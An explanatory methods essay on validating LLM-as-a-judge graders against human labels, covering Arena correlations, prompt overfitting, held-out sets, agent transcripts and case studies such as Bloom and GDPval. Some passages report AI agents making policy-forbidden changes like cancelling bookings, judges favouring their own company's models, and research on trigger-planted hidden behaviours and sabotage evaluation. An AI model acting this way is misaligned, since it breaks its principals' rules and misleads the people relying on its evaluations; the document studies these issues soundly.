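Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts taken from Chatbot Arena. In the original version, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, in both orders. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, advertise a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings. They obtained that figure after adjusting both the judge's scores and the Arena votes for length and for formatting such as headers, bold text and lists. Without those adjustments, the correlation with the Arena's English ranking of 13 April 2024 was 93.2%.

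The table adds rough intervals from Fisher's formula.

| Benchmark | Compared with | Models | Spearman | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Arena | 38 | 0.94 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena | 38 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena, April 2024 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.97 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena | about 10 | 0.30 | −0.41 to 0.78 |
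| Arena-Hard | Arena, April 2024 | 20 | 0.93 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Arena, hard prompts, style-controlled | 20 | 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The 0.30 comes from *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024), which reports percentages consistent with 45 pairs of models, the number that ten models make. The length-controlled AlpacaEval has no single correlation with human preference. Its correlation with the same website was 0.98, 0.92 or 0.30, depending largely on which models researchers included.

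The correlation also depends on the judge. With the same prompts and 20 models, Arena-Hard's correlation was 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% with Llama 3 70B. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, a third-party summary, the benchmark has since switched its judges to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, so the 2024 correlations do not describe the current ones.

Li and colleagues also showed how a high correlation can hide uncertainty about individual models. The MT-Bench benchmark, with GPT-4's scores, had a Spearman correlation of 89.9% with Arena over the same 20 models, but the intervals around its scores overlapped for 77% of pairs. They propose a confidence agreement score that gives a pair 1 if both rankings separate it and agree, −1 if they separate it and disagree, and 0 otherwise. Arena-Hard scored 90.9% and MT-Bench 26.6%. (An average over all pairs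 could not exceed the share of pairs that Arena separates, 85.8%, so the published scores probably leave some pairs out.)

A ranking can correlate with human preference even without a judge. Auto-Arena, which has models compete against one another, reported a correlation of 90.1% between Chatbot Arena and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Length-controlled AlpacaEval reached 90.3% in the same comparison. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so a correlation of 0.9 is weak evidence that a judge detects what people like about an answer. Evaluators could report the correlation for a simple exam beside the judge's to show how much the judge adds.

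### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests have given very mixed results. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, the Spearman correlation between judge and human rankings was typically 0.35 or less, and changing the judge often reordered the models.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared item-level and system-level agreement on the same data. Five judges saw 4,000 pairs of answers, each in both orders. Arena visitors had voted on these pairs in 2025. The answers came from nine models that were all fairly strong at the time, so no very weak model could raise the correlations.

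| Judge | Cohen's kappa with votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Pairs of models in the right order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 |

Before running the judges, Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The kappas are low partly because the study left out human votes for a tie but allowed the judges to call one, so every tie a judge called counted as a disagreement. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor result.

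More verdicts would not have corrected the weaker judges' rankings. Han and Kim tested samples of up to 100 verdicts on the 23 pairs of models where people had a clear preference. Opus's verdicts did not converge on the human order for eight pairs, Sonnet's for six and Luna's for 16. Some of the disagreement was bias towards particular companies. Opus and Sonnet both favoured Anthropic's models more than the voters did, and ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth where people ranked it seventh.

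### The Arena votes as a standard

These comparisons treat the Arena ranking as correct, but Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" because internet users may respond to surface features and miss factual errors. The need to control the votes for length and formatting supports that concern. The more than 82 million votes Arena had collected by June 2026 remove most of the random error from the ratings, but not the effect of preferences that voters share. In July 2026, Arena added a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

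Individual votes are also hard to predict. Han and Kim describe an Arena study in which 12 judges assessed 1,460 pairs of answers from 2026. Even when all 12 chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Voters may have been careless, or the judges may share tastes that people lack. With only one vote per pair, the study cannot distinguish these explanations, but asking several people to vote on the same pairs could.

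Voters' tastes also change, and Arena calls human preferences "a moving target", so a correlation with the 2024 ranking does not establish a correlation with today's ranking.

### When only the ranking matters

System-level agreement is the relevant measure for someone who only wants to rank clearly different models. They don't act on single verdicts, so a low kappa is not an objection in itself. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters about which model was better in 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference. Samples of 25 verdicts were enough on those 22 pairs, while human votes needed samples of 50 or more on eight of the 23.

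AutoEval, an automatic system that Arena introduced on 30 July 2026, provides further support. It replaces votes on new models with predictions from a model trained on millions of past votes. It is not an LLM judge in the usual sense, and Arena found that it predicted preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5. Its ranking of models released after its training data ended had a correlation above 0.98 with live votes.

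Arena also published the pairwise accuracy for different rating gaps, which is more informative. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 10-point lead wins only about 51.4% of votes. Live votes could not separate models within 5 points of each other. These results support Arena's recommendation to use AutoEval for tasks such as shortlisting models before a full human evaluation, but the same company collected the votes, trained the system and tested it.

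Even a metric that often gets close comparisons wrong can be useful over many rounds of development. Deutsch and colleagues argue that some reported improvements in summarisation are false, but that consistent gains over the years probably reflect better systems. A team choosing between two versions of one model can't rely on errors averaging out, because it has only one pair, which is probably close. It needs to know the judge's accuracy on pairs with a similar gap, or to have people compare the two versions directly.

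## Testing whether the agreement holds outside the validation set

An agreement figure can be correct, precise and fair to the human raters, and still not apply to the items a team uses the judge on. The team may have chosen the judge using the same labels that produced the figure, which makes the figure too high. Or those items may differ from the validation items in a way that affects the judge.

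### Choosing a judge with the labels that test it

Teams rarely keep the first judge they try. They reword the prompt, compare models, move the pass mark or switch agreement statistics, then keep the combination that agrees best with the human labels. Every combination's score depends partly on luck, and choosing the highest usually means choosing one that luck has inflated, so agreement is likely to be lower on new examples.

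If all the candidates are really equally good, the best one's score will be too high by about:

inflation = c × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

The standard error is for a single candidate's score. ρ is the correlation between the candidates' scores, which is above zero because all candidates grade the same items. The multiplier c is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20. The table assumes that every candidate truly agrees with the panel on 85% of items and that ρ is 0.5.

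| Candidates | Best score expected on 100 items | Best score expected on 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.4% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 87.9% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| 20 | 89.7% | 87.4% |

Five prompts tried on four models already make 20 candidates. The inflation is smaller when one candidate is clearly the best, because it then wins on merit. (With few labels a team may also pick the wrong judge, as described earlier, but a lucky score is inflated even when the choice is right.)

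Tuning a prompt can inflate agreement more than choosing from a fixed list, because each revision responds to particular disagreements in the labelled sample. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. Nine models turned short structured facts, which were true, altered or fictional, into sentences in four languages. A judge then scored how faithful each sentence was to its facts, from 1 to 5. The researchers labelled 540 outputs and repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring the scores of one judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, closer to their own. After fixing the prompt, they labelled another 108 outputs and tested it with five judges. The table gives kappa with quadratic weights.

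| Judge | 540 tuning items | 108 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Kochelka and colleagues suggest that the prompt had overfitted to DeepSeek's mistakes on the tuning items and did not suit its mistakes in general. The comparison supports this. The other four judges did about as well on the held-out items as before, so those items can't simply have been harder, and running DeepSeek twice with the same prompt changed its kappa by only 0.024. With 108 items, a rough interval for the 0.350 is 0.17 to 0.51, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain.

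The choice of judge would have changed the study's conclusion. Kimi's faithfulness scores were 0.049 points lower when the facts were altered, and DeepSeek's were 0.177 points lower. DeepSeek's scores alone would have supported a clear claim that models are less faithful to facts they disbelieve. Kimi's stable kappa does not establish that the smaller effect is real. On the labelled outputs, Kimi scored sentences about true facts 0.35 points higher than people did and sentences about altered facts 0.16 points higher. The 0.19-point difference is nearly four times the 0.049-point effect, and the researchers accept that they cannot cleanly separate the two.

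Setting a pass mark in advance prevents some of this, but only if the plan names the statistic. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) used judges to decide whether disaster situation reports contained each of 15 kinds of information. The plan required agreement of at least 0.7 on 100 hand-labelled items but did not specify the statistic.

| Judge | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa, linear |
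|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 86% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91% | 0.80 | 0.81 |

All four judges pass on percent agreement, two on weighted kappa and one on ordinary kappa. Kumar's scoring code, written before the labelling, used percent agreement, but some notes from that time used kappa, so the study reports both. Qwen's figures leave out ten items on which it gave no usable verdict. Counting those as disagreements would lower its agreement to 77% and move it from second place to last.

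### Locking away a test set

The remedy is to divide the labelled items before trying any judge:

1. Split the items at random into a development set and a test set. Keep related items together, so that all the summaries of one article are on the same side.
2. Use only the development set to choose the prompt, any examples in it, the model, the pass mark and the statistic.
3. Write down these choices and the result the judge has to reach.
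4. Run the judge on the test set once and report the figure, whatever it is.
5. If the judge fails and the team changes it, label new items for the next test. The old test items can join the development set.

The test set should have the full number of items that the team calculated in advance, because the published margin of error depends on it. Kochelka and colleagues instead tuned on five times as many items as they held out, which is why the 0.350 is so imprecise. They also looked at the held-out results before choosing Kimi, so their choice was not independent of that sample. This probably inflated Kimi's figure very little, because they chose Kimi for its balance of agreement and cost, even though Claude Opus 5 had scored higher on both samples.

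### When the items change

A test set from the same source as the development set can show whether tuning inflated the agreement, but not whether the agreement holds on a new kind of item. Half of Kumar's 100 items came from reports by humanitarian organisations and half from reports written by language models. Luna's kappa with the human labels was 0.762 on the organisations' reports and 0.470 on the machine-written ones. Gemini's fell less, from 0.861 to 0.730.

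There were only about 50 items of each kind. If the mix of labels was similar in both halves, Luna's kappas correspond to about 89% and 76% agreement, and a rough interval for the drop in kappa runs from about zero to 0.6. One person did all the labelling, on reports about a single cyclone. The result is a reason to be cautious about Luna, but it doesn't give a firm estimate of how much its agreement drops.

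This matters because the study compares machine-written reports with professional ones, and Luna was the main check on whether the findings held for other disasters. For the cyclone, Luna scored the professional reports higher for completeness than the best set of machine-written reports (0.845 to 0.819), while Gemini scored the machine-written set very slightly higher (0.827 to 0.821). When a judge is less accurate on one side of a comparison, an overall agreement of 83% is weak evidence that the comparison is right.

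*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, found a similar split in German law when it applied the Alternative Annotator Test with five raters. The judge passed on 30 human-written solutions, where it beat three of the five raters, but failed on 15 solutions by language models, where it beat none. The test usually needs 50 to 100 items, so the failure may partly reflect the small sample. Still, the pass applies only to human writing, so a team that planned to grade language models would have no evidence that the judge could do so.

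### Questions the judge cannot answer

Some new items are too hard for the judge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested for this by separating the questions a judge could answer itself from those it could not. Six models answered 200 questions, 160 on business and finance and 40 from the maths and reasoning parts of MT-Bench. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer right or wrong, using a correct reference answer. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the correct reference.

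The table gives three judges' kappas with the analysts' labels when the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
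| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without the correct answer as a reference, Phi-4 did no better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly. Agreement recovered once the judges had the correct answer, so noisy human labels can't explain most of the gap, although hard questions may also be hard for people to mark.

An overall agreement figure hides this weakness when the judge can answer most of the validation questions. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of the answers to questions it can solve and 65% of the answers to questions it can't. If it can solve 80% of the validation questions, its overall agreement is 89%. On a harder benchmark where it can solve only 40%, agreement falls to 77% with the same judge and prompt. The problem is worse when a weaker model judges a stronger one, because the judge often can't answer the questions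 that show what the stronger model can do.

Giving the judge a correct reference answer removes most of the gap. In the same study, GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed that they were correct, so checking model-written references may be enough. The check is necessary because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references they took from MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent. Slightly wrong references led judges to mark correct answers wrong, and could be worse than an unrelated reference or none at all.

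The improvement has limits. The analysts and the judges used the same reference answers, so an error in a reference would mislead both and leave agreement high. Judges may also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), they often failed to grade by substituted references that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Overruling a false reference might do no harm, but the same habit would keep a correct reference from fixing a judge's mistake.

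Current models can answer many questions that these judges got wrong, so the kappas are out of date, but the method still applies. The released *No Free Labels* data have one row for each human label, and anyone can repeat the split with a newer judge. For other tasks, a team can have the judge answer the validation questions first and then report agreement separately for the ones it got right and wrong.

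The judges also marked wrong answers correct more often when they had written the answers themselves, especially with no reference or with their own answer as the reference. A judge validated on other companies' models may therefore accept too many wrong answers when a team uses it to grade models from the judge's own family.

### Judging what an agent did

Agents use tools as well as writing text, so a judge that grades conversations well can still miss a harmful action. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark. The agents could change airline bookings or shop orders in a database, and a policy document set out which changes were allowed. The benchmark's own scoring program, called native scoring, compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones. The LLM judge, GPT-4.1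 mini, instead read the transcript and the log of the agent's actions, without seeing the policy.

The judge gave the same verdict on a second run 98.2% of the time, but matched native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Agreement ranged from 48.8% for one agent's airline conversations to 68.3% for another agent's shop conversations.

Native scoring is a program and can be wrong, so two people labelled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 of the conversations, without seeing any automatic verdict. When the sample was weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, native scoring matched the human labels in 81.8% of cases and the judge matched them in 58.4%. Passing every conversation would have matched them in 56.8%. Nearly all of the judge's errors were passes for conversations that the people had labelled as handled incorrectly. In 11 of the labelled conversations,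 the agent made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a booking against the policy, and the judge passed all 11.

A newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better, with 73.7% agreement on the same question, but still passed six of the 11. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. That was to be expected, because Im counted only cases in which the agent made a change that the task did not call for. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, agreed on 84.2% of the task labels before discussing them. The evidence is good enough to conclude that consistent verdicts on transcripts do not replace checking the agent's actions.

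### Scores that combine several verdicts

Many benchmarks combine several verdicts into one result, and small errors in the verdicts can become large errors in that result. Some benchmarks count a success if any of several attempts passes, while others require an output to pass every check on a list. The table shows the effect on the combined result if the judge's errors are independent.

| Judge's error rate on one verdict | Five bad attempts count as a success | A perfect output fails at least one of ten checks |
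|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% |

A judge with 95% accuracy could therefore produce a 23% success rate for a system that never succeeds. Judges often repeat the same mistake on similar outputs, which makes the combined error smaller. If the judge always misjudged either all five attempts or none, the false success rate would be only 5%. Accuracy on single verdicts is the same in both cases, so people need to label complete sets of attempts or checks to measure the combined error.

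Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used a metric of the first kind. They tested SAR, a method that trains a model to describe behaviour it has picked up in training, such as switching to French after a trigger. They asked each of eight models 100 questions about its behaviour and collected five answers to each question. A judge decided whether each answer described the right behaviour, and a question counted as a hit if any of its five answers did. The average hit rate was 0.66 for SAR and 0.39 for an older method, Introspection Adapters.

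Six human raters then checked the judge's labels. After their corrections, the same method came out ahead as before on every model but one, where the change favoured SAR. The sizes of several effects were less stable. The judge had marked some answers as both correct and broad, meaning that they described a general tendency and not just examples from the training data. The raters agreed with only about 30% of those labels.

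Both methods also produced confident descriptions of behaviour that the model did not have. By the judge's labels, these made up 59% of the older method's answers and 29% of SAR's, a twofold reduction. By the raters' labels, the reduction was only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 (about 23% to 41%). The judge was accurate enough to show which method was better, but not how much better.

A combined score can also stay close to the score from human labels. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents follow written skill specifications, had people check 941 of its judge's decisions on 50 tasks, and they agreed with about 96%. With the skill available, the strict completion scores built from such decisions were 52% and 56% in two runs of the judge (26 and 28 tasks) and 54% with the human labels (27 tasks). Similar totals can still hide errors that cancel out, so it also helps to count the tasks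 on which the judge and the people reached different results.

The same principle applies to a difference between two groups. The faithfulness study measured the gap between true and altered facts, so the relevant check was whether people found the same gap, which kappa on single sentences does not measure.

### When to validate again

A validation result is specific to a particular judge version, prompt, task and set of graded models. When one of these changes, the team first needs to know whether it can reuse its human labels.

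| Change | Can the team reuse its labels? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version | Yes | Run it on the labelled items and compare the verdicts one by one |
| New prompt, same question | Yes | Revise on the development set, then run the final version on the test set |
| New definition of the quality | No | Have people label the items again under the new definition |
| New task or subject | No | Label a sample of the new items |
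| New graded model | Only for models like the old ones | Label a sample of the new model's outputs |
| New way of combining verdicts | If people labelled complete sets | Recalculate the combined result from both sets of labels |

The judge can change even if the team changes nothing. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs instead of human judges?*, point out that companies may retrain or retire closed models at any time, which can make later comparisons invalid or impossible. So a team should save the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, along with its verdict on every labelled item, and rerun it on those items at regular intervals.

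Some verdicts will change on every rerun, so the team also has to measure how many change when everything else stays the same. Kochelka and colleagues did this before testing whether telling the judge which facts were true affected its scores. An identical rerun changed 11.1% of DeepSeek's scores, while adding that information changed 23.5% and lowered agreement with people. For Kimi, the shares were 8.9% and 11.1%, a difference too small to attribute to the new prompt.

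The effect of a prompt change depends on the model, so a team has to test the combination of model and prompt it will use. When Im gave the policy document to three judges, GPT-4.1 mini still passed all 11 forbidden changes, and GPT-4.1 passed ten. GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right, and its agreement with people on task correctness fell from 73.7% to 58.0%. A team that kept the prompt and switched from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.6 Sol would have replaced a judge that passed almost everything with one that failed most of the conversations the agent handled correctly.

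For a new task or graded model, about 200 new items give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in agreement from 90% to 80%, if the original test set was about as large. Detecting smaller drops takes many more items. It helps to mix in some of the old items without telling the raters. If people label those items differently than before, the raters have changed and not just the judge.

Corrections that people make while reviewing the judge's verdicts are a poor substitute for new labels from a blind sample. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that this kind of correction loop leads to rubber-stamping. The corrections can help a team find mistakes and revise the prompt, but labels for the next test should come from people who have not seen the verdicts. If that test shows a modest, steady bias, the team may be able to adjust the results for it and keep the judge.

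## What an outsider can check when the labels are not published

A reader with only the paper can still work out a good deal from its numbers. If the outputs the judge graded are public, the reader can also repeat the comparison on a small scale with new raters.

### Working backwards from the published numbers

Besides a rough margin of error, a reader can sometimes recover kappa, which needs only percent agreement and both graders' label frequencies.

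Papers often report how often the human raters gave each label, but not how often the judge did. Suppose a panel passed 90 of 100 answers and the judge agreed with the panel on 90 of the 100. The ten disagreements might be answers that the panel failed and the judge passed, answers that the panel passed and the judge failed, or a mixture.

| Failures the judge missed (of 10) | Good answers it failed (of 90) | Judge's pass rate | Kappa |
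|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 8 | 84% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 2 | 96% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The published figures therefore fit both a judge that catches every failure and one that catches none, and kappa can be anywhere from 0 to about 0.62. The judge's pass rate on the validation items would be enough to calculate kappa and the share of failures caught. The judge's pass rate on the whole benchmark is a reasonable substitute if the validation items were a random sample. If the paper gives neither the judge's pass rate nor the human raters', 90% agreement is consistent with a kappa anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.80.

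Medical benchmarks often report macro-F1 instead. The F1 for a label is twice the number of items to which both graders gave it, divided by the total number of times the two graders used it. Macro-F1 is the average over the labels. When there are two labels, it converts exactly to Scott's pi:

pi = 2 × macro-F1 − 1

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, reports both macro-F1 and kappa for two physicians. Their macro-F1 of 0.756 converts to a kappa of 0.512, which matches the published value.

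An outsider can check much more when a paper prints a confusion matrix. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) prints one for 521 parts of references that a judge and a person each sorted into three categories. They agreed on 419, or 80%, and the kappa calculated from the matrix is 0.67. The judge used one of the error labels 158 times and the person used it 112 times, which supports the study's statement that its judge was too harsh.

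Readers can also test published figures against each other, because percent agreement and kappa together imply a level of chance agreement:

chance agreement = (percent agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

*EUDAIMONIA* reports 86.7% agreement (kappa 0.71) between people and the judge, and 88.9% agreement (kappa 0.76) between people. Both pairs of figures imply chance agreement of about 54%, as they should if they cover the same items. A large mismatch would suggest different items or a mistake.

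When three graders have labelled the same items, a reader can use the agreement rate for each pair to work out roughly how often each grader sided with each of the others. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a safety study of how profit mandates affect language models, had two people (annotators 1 and 2) and a panel of LLM judges label 100 outputs. The two people agreed on 76 outputs, the judges agreed with annotator 1 on 76, and the judges agreed with annotator 2 on 90. The judges therefore differed from the people on at most five of the 76 outputs where the people agreed. On the other 24, the judges agreed with annotator 2 at least 14 times and with annotator 1 at most five times.

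The study concludes that, on the distinction behind its main result, the judges agree with each annotator at least as well as the two annotators agree with each other. The kappas support this (0.71 and 0.81, against 0.68 between the annotators), but on disputed outputs the judges mostly agreed with the same annotator. Only one of the two had expertise in safety or compliance, so it matters whether that was the one the judges agreed with.

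### Repeating the comparison with new raters

A small replication could follow these steps:

1. Draw items at random from the released outputs, and fix the number in advance.
2. Write out the rubric as the judge received it, with a rule for doubtful cases.
3. Recruit at least two raters who know the subject. Hide the judge's verdicts and the other raters' labels from them.
4. Run the stated judge with the stated prompt and settings, or use its published verdicts if there are any.
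5. Compare the judge with each rater, and the raters with one another, using both the paper's statistic and one that suits the labels.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a design worth copying. The researchers randomly drew three items for each of 53 diseases or conditions, 159 in all. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics graded the answers without seeing each other's judgments or the automated grader's. The baseline for each physician came from the other two, and a fourth physician settled disagreements between those two.

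The study's pass rule is less convincing. The grader could pass if its confidence interval included the physicians' average score, so a smaller sample would make passing easier by widening the interval. Also, all the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Blinding made a large difference in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026). Expert graders first wrote their own rubrics and scored answers independently, and their scores correlated at only 0.54 with the judge's. After seeing the judge's scores, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable.

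A second language model is cheaper than human raters, but two models can agree with each other more than two humans do. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies gave identical labels to 67 of 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60. That was three times the kappa between the study's two human graders, a non-expert and a professional annotation team. The researchers paid the professional team a fixed fee and promised publicly not to adjust any label to improve agreement with a model. Any replication could take both precautions.

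An outsider has to compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another on the same items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 published studies on 100 texts each. In the seven studies with more reliable human labels, people's average agreement with one another was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with people at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the human figure was 0.28 and those models scored 0.29 to 0.44. An outsider could not tell whether a model's score of 0.40 was poor or good without knowing which kind of task it came from.

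### Interpreting a different result

Suppose a paper reports 90% agreement on 300 items, and a replication finds 82% on 150. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 15 points, so random variation in which items were chosen probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The replication is evidence that the 90% does not hold for the replication's raters, judge version and items. Any of these may have changed since the original study, so the lower figure is not evidence that the original researchers made a mistake.

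The choice of items can change how a judge compares with human raters, even when the labels stay the same. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark from 2025, has a public file of physicians' labels. *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of open medical models, calculated a macro-F1 of 0.672 between physicians on the full file. The figure was 0.728 on the 52 cases that *JHealthBench-L* shares with that file. The English-language graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on those 52 cases, which is about level with the physicians' figure for the full file but clearly below their figure for the same cases.

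An outsider can narrow down why agreement is lower than published by changing one thing at a time. Running a new judge on the old items and labels tests the judge, and having new raters label some of the old items tests the panel. If the old labels are unavailable, the best remaining evidence is how well the new raters agree with one another. If their agreement is much lower than the published human baseline, the new items are probably harder to label or the new instructions harder to apply, and the judge may be no worse than before.

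### Judges that are no longer available

An outsider may be unable to rerun the stated judge because its model has been retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.1 as retired on 5 August 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and requests to retired models fail. These dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and Google's service set their own schedules, so a reader may still be able to run the judge there. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies.

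OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The company gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but as little as two weeks for some previews. If a paper used a preview model as its judge, that model could therefore be shut down before anyone reads the paper.

An outsider may also be unable to reproduce a judge's settings, even if the paper recorded them. For example, Anthropic's newest programming interface rejects the temperature setting, which controls random variation in a model's output, so an outsider can't set it to 0 to match the original study.

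A silent update to the judge model is harder to notice than its retirement. A dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 identifies one version, but a name such as chatgpt-4o-latest can refer to different versions over time. If the paper prints some of the judge's verdicts, a reader can run the judge on those items several times. New verdicts that match one another but not the printed ones suggest that the model or its settings have changed, though a handful of examples is weak evidence.

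Replicating the study with a replacement judge can show whether the method works with a current model, but it can't confirm the original figure. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

### Three laboratory validations

Bloom, GDPval and HealthBench are evaluations from 2025 whose developers compared an automated grader with human graders. Anthropic's researchers made Bloom, and OpenAI made the other two. The three evaluations differ greatly in what an outsider can check.

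| | Bloom | GDPval | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Claude Opus 4.1 | Grader based on GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
| Items | 40 transcripts | Outputs for 208 tasks | 29,511 pairings of a response and a criterion |
| Raters | Number not stated | Three experts per output in the main results | 186 physicians, two to five per item |
| Statistic | Spearman correlation | Percent agreement with half credit for ties | Macro-F1 |
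| Judge and people | 0.86 | 65.7% | 0.709 |
| People with one another | Not stated | 70.8% | 0.672 |
| Public material | Code and configurations | Task prompts, reference files and a grading service | Each physician's labels, with rater codes |
| What an outsider can recompute | An interval, and comparisons between judges | Rough bounds | Human agreement, and any new judge's agreement |

### Bloom

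*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) generates test conversations and has a judge score them from 1 to 10 for a behaviour such as sycophancy or sabotage. The researchers finished setting up the judge before they labelled 40 transcripts, so they did not tune it on those labels. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels was 0.86. An outsider can put that figure and the number of transcripts into Fisher's formula, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.92.

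The transcripts cover 12 behaviours, with three to four transcripts for each, which is too few to validate the judge on any one behaviour. The researchers also picked transcripts from across the range of scores, which tests the whole scale but probably raised the correlation.

Bloom's main result is the share of conversations scoring 7 or more, and a correlation doesn't show how often the judge and people fall on the same side of that threshold. Gupta and colleagues address this with a diagram that matches Opus's low, medium and high scores to the human ones. They report the best agreement at the two extremes and no systematic error in the few large disagreements. A reader could estimate the counts by measuring the widths of the diagram's lines, but a table would be better.

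Anthropic also published the correlations between every pair of scorers. Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.856 with the human scores, Sonnet 4.5 had 0.747, and the two models had 0.852 with each other. An outsider can use these three numbers in a standard test of whether Opus was better than Sonnet, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because Opus was the best of 11 candidates. GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.468 with the human scores, and GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download and keep, had only 0.234.

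The configurations behind the 40 transcripts are public, but running them again produces new conversations, which would need new labels. An outsider would probably also need a new judge, because Anthropic has retired both of the best ones on its platforms. Opus judged 16 models from several companies, and Claude models had the lowest rates of bad behaviour overall. The correlation doesn't show whether Opus was lenient towards Claude models, but comparing its scores with the unpublished human labels, separately for Claude and for other models, would.

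### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives models professional tasks, such as writing a legal brief, and experts compare the results with a professional's work without knowing which is which. Each verdict is scored 1 if the model's work is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the professional's is better. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores. The study compares both the automated grader and each expert with single experts, so the human baseline of 70.8% is a fair comparison for the automated grader.

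The 65.7% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because experts usually preferred the professional's work. According to Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, a public version of the test, OpenAI's leaderboard gives GPT-5 at low reasoning effort 31.9% wins and 34.6% wins and ties combined. At those rates, a grader that always chose the professional's work would score 66.8%. If both graders in each comparison had those label frequencies, weighted kappa would be about 0.23 for the automated grader and 0.34 for a second expert. These figures are only illustrative because the agreement averages cover several models, but they show why the label frequencies should be public.

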